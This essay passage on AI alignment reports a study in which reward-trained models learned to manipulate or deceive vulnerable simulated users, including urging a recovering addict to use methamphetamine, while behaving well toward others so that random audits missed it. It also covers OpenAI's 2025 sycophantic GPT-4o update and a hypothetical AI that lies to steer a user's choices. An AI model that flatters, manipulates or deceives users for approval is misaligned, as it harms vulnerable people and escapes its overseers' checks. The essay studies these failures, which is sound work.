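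The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users whose approval they could win that way. In one conversation, a taxi driver recovering from methamphetamine addiction was struggling at work, and the model told him he needed a small hit of the drug to get through the week. Even when only 2 percent of users were open to such manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treated everyone else appropriately. A company that read a random sample of conversations might therefore find little wrong.

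The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out harmful answers before the first model could learn from them. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they made the models manipulative in subtler ways. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen with real people. But it does show that training a model to please users can teach it to encourage drug use without anyone intending that.

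OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in the same year. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the updated model had tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

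Both systems learned from a signal that resembles Martin's opinion on Friday night, though neither had the goal of making people happy. Someone who rates an answer as soon as he reads it can't take into account how he will feel about it the next day. Designers could ask for another rating a week later, which might well have helped the taxi driver. This would help less with a drug or an argument that changed people's standards as well as their moods, because they might still approve of it after a year.

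### Asking what people would want

Yudkowsky's alternative is extrapolated volition. In the 2006 exchange with Hibbard, he says his argument about examples leads towards this idea, because he might want to label the examples differently if he knew more or thought faster. His 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

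This would probably exclude giving Martin cocaine. If he could vividly imagine Saturday and were more the person he wishes he were, he would probably ask for help with his business instead. The harmless drug is a harder case. If some people would still want it after much reflection and others wouldn't, the AI would have no common wish to act on and might leave the choice to individuals, which would be reasonable.

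The result depends much on who does the extrapolating and where they begin. If an AI started with people whose brains it had already rewired, they might approve of the rewiring however much they learned, so it would have to start with people as they were before it intervened. Even then, a willing addict might remain willing after long reflection. Nobody knows how to do this extrapolation or check the result, and Barnett regards Yudkowsky's proposal more as an ideal than as a minimum standard for safety.

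### Several values instead of one

Another response is to give the AI several aims, including happiness. Yudkowsky argues that optimising for some of our values and ignoring the rest is like caring only about the happiness of men. Women might not do too badly, because many men are happier when their wives and daughters are happy, but we would hardly call the outcome good.

*AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster, proposes testing any set of values by asking whether a life that scored highly on a measure based on them would be good for the person living it. It recommends lists of objective goods as a rough check. On such a list, a permanently drugged life might score well for pleasure and badly for almost everything else. A hedonist would accept the test itself but dispute the list.

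The result also depends on how the AI combines the scores. Suppose an ordinary life scores 5 for pleasure, 7 for friendship and 6 for knowledge, while a life on a permanent high scores 40 for pleasure and zero for the others. Adding the scores gives the ordinary life 18 and the permanent high 40, so the AI would favor the drug even though it counts friendship and knowledge. If the AI instead rates each life by its lowest score, the ordinary life comes out ahead, 5 to zero. But under that method, a new friendship wouldn't improve the rating of someone whose lowest score was for pleasure.

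An AI with several values can treat a harmless half-hour high on Fridays differently from a permanent one. The half-hour would add slightly to Martin's pleasure and might leave his friendships and knowledge untouched, so the AI could count it as a small benefit. With real cocaine, that benefit would disappear if the comedown took away more pleasure than the high had given him, or if he stopped ringing his sister. The AI would need to detect such losses, even though friendship is harder to measure than smiles.

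### Flourishing as the aim

In May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues proposed human flourishing as an aim for AI, calling this positive alignment. Flourishing is close to eudaimonia, and it seems to exclude the rewired brains of 2008, since people who do nothing but feel blissful leave most of their capacities unused. It also suits an assistant that deals with people over months or years. Such an assistant could notice that Martin was seeing less of his friends, even if he approved of every conversation he had with it.

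But designers can't build an AI to promote flourishing without some account of what flourishing is. If they measure it with a questionnaire, cocaine might raise Martin's score, and the AI would then have the same reason to drug him as an AI rewarded for making people smile. If they use a list of worthwhile activities, they have to decide whether dancing at a party while high on cocaine belongs on it.

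An AI that promotes flourishing could also become overbearing. Suppose Martin has tried the harmless drug, understands it and enjoys it on Fridays, but the AI judges that he would flourish more if he learned the piano. It might suggest lessons, and he might be grateful. But if it hid the drug or lied about the supply, it would override his judgement about how to spend his evening, and many people would consider making such choices for oneself part of a flourishing life. Before the AI is able to persuade Martin to accept the lessons, its designers would have to decide how much his refusal should count.
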